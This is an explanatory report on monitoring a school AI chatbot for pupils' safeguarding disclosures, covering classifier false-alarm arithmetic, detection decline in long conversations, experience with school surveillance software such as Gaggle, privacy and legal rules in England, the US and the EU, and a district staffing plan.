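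Testers should use the finished app through a test pupil's account and check that an alert reaches a member of staff. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's alerts to parents in much the same way. If testers send 100 invented disclosures and staff receive 90 alerts, the system's sensitivity to messages like those is probably between 83% and 94%. Pupils often write less plainly than testers do, so its sensitivity to real disclosures may be lower.

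Real conversations show how the chatbot handles things that nobody thought to test. But the rubric scores the chatbot's replies, so a conversation with a child who is in danger at home will pass if the chatbot responds well. Monitoring therefore has to check each conversation separately for whether the reply was good and whether an adult should step in. An adult needs the pupil's name to help, although reviewers can judge the reply without it.

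Some harm doesn't show in any single conversation. *It is the journey not the destination* argues that risk often builds up over long dialogues, while most safety tests score one end point after a few scripted turns. People can get worse without receiving a plainly unsafe reply, for example by using a chatbot compulsively, losing sleep or withdrawing from others. To notice this, a school would have to track how long and how late pupils use the chatbot over several weeks.

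When live use reveals a bad reply, testers can write several scenarios based on it, plus a harmless question on the same subject. They should keep these separate from the original set so that its scores stay comparable from month to month. The new tests will mostly cover faults that monitoring already catches, so the school still needs people to try new attacks on the chatbot from time to time.

### How many alerts a classifier would raise

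Even a good classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Precision, the share of flagged messages that are truly concerning, depends on the base rate:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a hypothetical district, pupils send the chatbot 200,000 messages a week, of which 0.05% are concerning. The district's classifier flags 90% of the concerning messages and 1% of the others. A second check then keeps 95% of the true flags and removes 95% of the false ones.

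| Stage | Concerning messages | Harmless messages | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages in a week | 100 | 199,900 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | 1,999 | 4% |
| Left after the second check | About 86 | About 100 | 46% |

If a counsellor needs five minutes to read each flag in context, the classifier alone would create about 174 hours of reading a week, more than four full-time jobs. Adding the second check cuts this to about 15 hours.

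These figures are illustrative. The base rate matches OpenAI's estimate for signs of suicidal thinking in ChatGPT messages, but pupils doing homework may write such messages less often. At a tenth of that rate, there would be ten concerning messages a week. The two checks together would forward eight or nine of them along with the same 100 false alarms, so precision would be about 8%.

The calculation also assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the classifier's. Two language models with similar training are likely to share some errors. Both may flag an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* as a cry for help or miss a child's quiet remark about home. If the second check removed only 70% of the false flags, about 600 would remain and precision would be 12%.

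A second check also can't recover what the classifier missed. In this example, 14 or 15 concerning messages a week would raise no alert, ten of them because the classifier never flagged them. Those ten are among nearly 198,000 unflagged messages, so a counsellor who read 500 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of finding any of them. Reading messages that scored just below the threshold, as Rori's staff did, finds more, but only borderline ones. Testing with invented disclosures is the more practical way to measure how much the system misses.

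Asking the student could be another second check. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a wellbeing chatbot for schools that screens every message students type. If it detects a risk, it asks the student whether it has understood correctly. A student who says yes chooses what is happening from a short list that includes fear of being hurt by someone else. In severe cases, the chatbot asks about the level of risk, gives the student a crisis line and helps them write a safety plan, while staff get an email and a text message. If the student says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours.

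A pupil's answer is less likely than a second model's to repeat the classifier's mistakes. But a frightened child may say no, especially if an adult is in the room, and would then wait up to a day for someone to read the chat. A school that copies this step should have a person read the chat every time and use the pupil's answer only to decide how soon.

### Detection in long conversations

A classifier that works well on single messages may do worse late in a conversation. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues tested this with 49 language models and eight clinicians in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (2026). They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

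The researchers used 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some with suicidal thoughts and some without. They inserted these up to 200 turns deep in transcripts of five psychotherapy conversations and three synthetic ones. Models and clinicians both judged whether the statement showed suicidal thinking, and the models made 1.4 million judgments. The researchers measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

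Models from every family got worse as the conversation before the statement grew longer. Larger and newer models did better but still declined. The clinicians' average F1 was 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. However, eight of the nine proprietary models scored above the clinicians at 200 turns, so the decline is not a reason to replace the best models with people who read everything.

Kalinich and colleagues then tested 12 of the best models on conversations of up to 1,500 turns. Performance depended on the content of the earlier conversation as well as its length, and fell most after adversarial material. Repeating the instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in therapy conversations, recovering 89% of the loss, but recovered only 38% in adversarial ones.

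A school's supplier can repeat the classifier's instructions immediately before the message it judges, at almost no cost. Testers should also place some invented disclosures late in long conversations. The decline over long conversations may matter little for a maths tutor whose pupils send six messages at a time, and much more for a chatbot that keeps one thread open all year. The transcripts were not pupils' chats, and an inserted statement may fit its surroundings less well than a real disclosure would.

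A high F1 in a study is also a poor guide to precision in a school. If half of the messages in a test were concerning, the district's classifier would have an F1 of 0.94. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, its F1 on a week of real messages would be 0.08, because so few are concerning.

### What school monitoring software has caught

For years, American schools have used software that monitors pupils' emails, documents and searches. O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss's *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such software. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, and six said they had people to review the flags.

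The companies rarely publish false alarm rates, so most of the evidence comes from districts' records. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports an Associated Press analysis of alerts in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle, one of the largest companies, alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

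Gaggle's staff review flags before they alert a school, so the precision of about one in three is the rate after a human check. That is below the 46% in the worked example, though the software covers much more than chatbot messages. Despite the false alarms, Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

Bryan and Lurye (2025), in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, describe similar results in Vancouver, Washington. Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents there for possible suicide risk and almost 800 for possible violence. In one year, it raised alerts about roughly 10% of the district's pupils. A counsellor there said it was good for catching suicide and self-harm, but that students find a way round it once they know about it. The flagged material included role-play with AI chatbots, so some schools already read pupils' chatbot conversations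 without having planned to.

None of these districts knows how many pupils in danger the software missed, and the counts of alerts don't show that pupils are safer. Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the software measurably reduces suicide or violence, and a 2023 RAND study found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) had called monitoring pupils for self-harm unproven, and later evidence has not settled whether it works.

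The response to an alert can do more damage than the false alarm itself. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl in 2023 after Gaggle flagged a chat with friends in which she had made an offensive joke about killing people. Her mother says that officers strip-searched the girl and that she spent the night in a cell. State law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment.

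In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations for psychiatric examination. Some of those children may have been in serious danger, and for others a counsellor's visit might have been enough, but the figures don't show how many were in each group. Lurye quotes a lawyer who says many children remember such an examination as traumatic.

### What happens at night

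Twelve of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied said they monitor pupils around the clock. Only two said their own staff respond to crises, which can include calling the police. Most of these companies therefore monitor pupils at night, when schools are closed, but leave the response to the schools.

Gaggle phones school officials when it believes danger is imminent. Alerts often reach staff phones late in the evening, and if nobody answers, the company may ask the police to visit the pupil's home. Bryan and Lurye describe these visits as rare but give no figures. A police visit could save a child who has taken an overdose, but it could also frighten a family because of a short story the child wrote, or reveal to a violent parent that the child has talked about the violence.

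To help emergency contacts respond quickly at night, Gaggle also put students' privacy at risk by letting anyone with the link open its screenshots without a password. Vancouver's officials then mistakenly gave reporters such links, which exposed almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. Gaggle has since required a login, but only after the first 72 hours.

### Whether schools should read pupils' chats

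A school has a stronger case for reading pupils' conversations with its own chatbot than for reading their diaries or search histories, because the chatbot replies to the child and the school that supplied it shares responsibility for what it says. The school can't find out whether those replies are safe without looking at real conversations.

Some pupils also want an adult to read what they write. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been trafficked used the monitored account to communicate with staff, knowing they would see it. The Vancouver counsellor said families often don't know their child is struggling until the school calls.

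But monitoring can expose things a pupil had good reason to keep private. The leaked Vancouver screenshots may have revealed to school officials that at least six pupils were gay, transgender or struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had revealed a student's sexuality or gender identity to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the company an F for student privacy, according to EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025).

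Monitoring also affects some pupils more than others. O'Daffer and colleagues point out that pupils whose only device comes from the school are watched more than classmates who own a laptop, and that biased software may flag some groups more often. Ray and Boitey, in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*, raise the same worry about race.

Pupils who know that adults are reading may stop asking for help. A girl in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period, when she learned about Gaggle. Individual cases like hers and the Highline student's don't show which reaction is more common. If pupils do stop asking for help, alerts will fall, and a district could mistake this for an improvement in their wellbeing.

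Keeping the monitoring secret is a poor answer, because pupils who find out later have even more reason for distrust. In Durham, a teacher promised a student confidentiality for an assignment on mental health, unaware of the Gaggle monitoring software, which then reported what the student had written. A school can reduce the harm by telling pupils plainly what triggers an alert and who sees it, and by not setting alerts for sexuality, gender or ordinary unhappiness. It should also give pupils a way to reach a counsellor without going through the chatbot.

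### England's standards

England has detailed official expectations for these products in the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, guidance on product safety that the department last updated on 19 January 2026. It covers suppliers' duties from filtering to manipulation. Several parts bear directly on monitoring:

- The product should record prompts and responses, and alert staff to disclosures that suggest a child may need protection.
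- Before activation, the supplier should confirm the contact details of the school's designated safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection. High-risk alerts should reach that person within an agreed time.
- The product should detect signs of distress, including mentions of self-harm, phrases that suggest isolation, and spikes in use at night.
- Replies to a distressed pupil should always direct them to human help.
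- Suppliers should test new versions and models sufficiently before release, and publish a protocol for mental health crises.

The standards don't specify how many tests are sufficient, what failure rate is acceptable or how quickly staff must read an alert, so a school has to put those figures in its contract.

Following the list of distress signs literally would also produce many false alarms. The list includes any reference to conditions such as depression or psychosis, so a psychology essay would set off an alert just as a plea for help would. Lawrence's homework alerts suggest how quickly false alarms could add up.

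Under the standards, products should also avoid prompting pupils to talk about personal or emotionally sensitive matters. This is closer to the safety lead's rubric for the homework helper than to the school counsellor's. However, specialists in interviewing children recommend asking an open question after a disclosure. A supplier could reasonably argue that one such question doesn't break the rule if the pupil raised the subject, but the department doesn't address this.

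Privacy rules limit how schools can reuse conversations. The department expects products to store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, restrict access to authorised staff, and use the information for nothing else. It also says suppliers should not use pupils' work for product development without permission, which a parent or guardian must give if the pupil is under 18. To build a test from a live failure, testers should therefore write a new scenario with the same problem instead of copying the child's words.

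The standards are guidance and get their legal force from other laws. British data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing, and under the Information Commissioner's code for children's services, children should be told clearly when someone is monitoring them. The Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, such as those that search live websites.

That may soon change, because ministers announced plans on 10 November 2026 for a certification scheme that the department would run. Lucas (2026), in *Ed tech certification scheme*, reports that participation could become a legal requirement if too few suppliers join. The scheme would cover AI tutors, and suppliers would have to minimise the risk of emotional or developmental harm, according to Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026). The plans go further than the government's earlier position.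 5Rights Foundation criticised that position in *UK government declines to introduce edtech standards as classroom tech expands unchecked* because ministers had promised only to "consider consulting".

A certificate could still be based only on documents. The EDDS Institute, which has audited ten educational platforms, told Parliament that document-based assurance doesn't test whether a system operates safely in real conditions. It wants independent audits of how systems behave. Scheduled red-team tests on the live product would provide some evidence of that behaviour.

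### Law in the United States and the European Union

American federal law covers pupils' data in more detail than a chatbot's replies. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets schools share identifiable student information with contractors that perform school functions, which is how monitoring companies get access. It also gives parents a right to inspect their child's education records. A stored chat linked to a pupil's name may count as an education record, so a district should take legal advice before it stores a pupil's disclosure about a parent where that parent could ask to see it.

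The Children's Internet Protection Act requires schools that receive certain federal discounts to filter the web. O'Daffer and colleagues distinguish this filtering, which blocks pages, from surveillance that links flagged words to a named student. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires online services to get parents' consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Schools can generally give that consent on parents' behalf if the supplier uses the data only for education.

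None of these three laws sets a minimum accuracy for a classifier or a deadline for reading its alerts. Hurkadli and Stewart argue in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that policy has not kept up with classroom surveillance. State law fills some of the gaps, for example by requiring reports of suspected child abuse, and it can also remove discretion, as in Tennessee.

Courts may set further limits. Students in Lawrence are suing their district over Gaggle, which they call unconstitutional surveillance, and the case was still open in September 2026. In June, a federal judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith over requests for records about the software and ordered it to pay the students' attorney fees, the Lawrence Journal-World reported in *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). *Kansas students win records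 battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) puts the fees at more than $113,000. A district that monitors pupils should expect to have to show how its system performs.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to health data, which likely includes a flag that a pupil may be suicidal. A school needs a specific legal ground and an impact assessment to process such data.

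The EU's AI Act classes some educational systems as high-risk, including those that evaluate what pupils have learned or monitor exams for cheating. A tutor that grades pupils and steers their lessons is probably high-risk, but one that only answers questions may not be. The Act also bans systems that infer emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so it doesn't cover a classifier that reads only typed words. A tutor that inferred sadness from a child's voice would need to fit the medical or safety exception.

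### A monitoring plan for one district

This plan is for the district in the worked example, with 200,000 messages a week. It assumes an American district with counsellors in its schools, a privacy officer, and one staff member in charge of the chatbot, here called the chatbot lead. Districts should adjust the proposed times to their staff and state law.

| What needs review | Who reviews it | How fast |
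|---|---|---|
| Alerts that suggest immediate danger, such as a suicide plan or a child being hurt now | The counsellor on call, with a named deputy | Opens the alert within 10 minutes and tries to reach the pupil within 30 |
| Other serious alerts, such as self-harm or past abuse | A counsellor at the pupil's school | Reads it within two school hours and sees the pupil the same day |
| Unclear alerts, including those where the pupil says that nothing is wrong | The district's counselling team | Within 24 hours, including weekends |
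| 100 conversations without names, half of them chosen at random | A teacher and a counsellor, using the red-team rubric | Every week |
| Results of the fixed tests on the live app | The chatbot lead, with the supplier | Every Monday, and before any change goes live |
| A dangerous reply | The chatbot lead and the supplier | Roll back or switch off the same day, with new tests within five school days |
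| Alert figures, access to chats, and deletions | The privacy officer | Every month, with totals published each term |

Most of the staff time goes to helping pupils. Reading about 185 alerts takes 15 hours a week. If each of the 86 genuine alerts leads to 45 minutes with a different pupil, that adds about 64 hours. The district would need two full-time counsellors for this work, though fewer if a handful of pupils sent many of the messages. Vancouver paid Gaggle about as much as one extra counsellor would have cost. Benjamin Boudreaux, who helped write the RAND study, told reporters that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

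The chatbot closes at 9 p.m., and the counsellor stays on call until 10 to deal with late messages. After closing, the app shows the number of a crisis line that is open all night. Some pupils will turn to another chatbot at midnight, where no school counsellor will see what they write. That is a loss, but keeping the school's chatbot open all night without paying someone to answer alerts would give pupils the false impression that somebody is there. A district that can fund a night rota can extend the hours.

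When an alert suggests immediate danger, the app shows a message that counsellors wrote in advance. The message names the crisis line and says that a counsellor is reading the chat. The app also lets the counsellor join. Rori's filter, by contrast, ended the chat and left the student to wait.

Software never contacts parents or the police by itself. The counsellor decides whether to call home, but contacts child protection services instead if a child has described harm by someone there. The counsellor calls the police when a life is in danger and nobody else can reach the pupil in time. The district's lawyer should list in advance the cases where state law requires a report, so that the counsellor doesn't have to look them up while handling one.

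The teacher and counsellor who review chatbot quality see a code instead of each pupil's name. If they find a disclosure that the classifier missed, the privacy officer can match the code to the pupil, and a counsellor follows up that day. The district deletes unflagged chats after 30 days. It tells pupils and parents all of this before the first login, in words that an eleven-year-old can follow.

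Once a month, sometimes in the evening, the chatbot lead sends an invented disclosure from a test account without warning the counsellors and records how long they take to open it. If they miss the ten-minute target twice in a term, the district shortens the chatbot's hours until it has enough staff. If counsellors complain of too many false alarms, the supplier may raise the classifier's threshold only after showing, on a fresh set of invented disclosures, how many more disclosures the classifier would miss.

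Counsellors also record whether each genuine alert was news to them. After a term, the district will know how many pupils the chatbot flagged first and how many a teacher, friend or parent had already raised concerns about.
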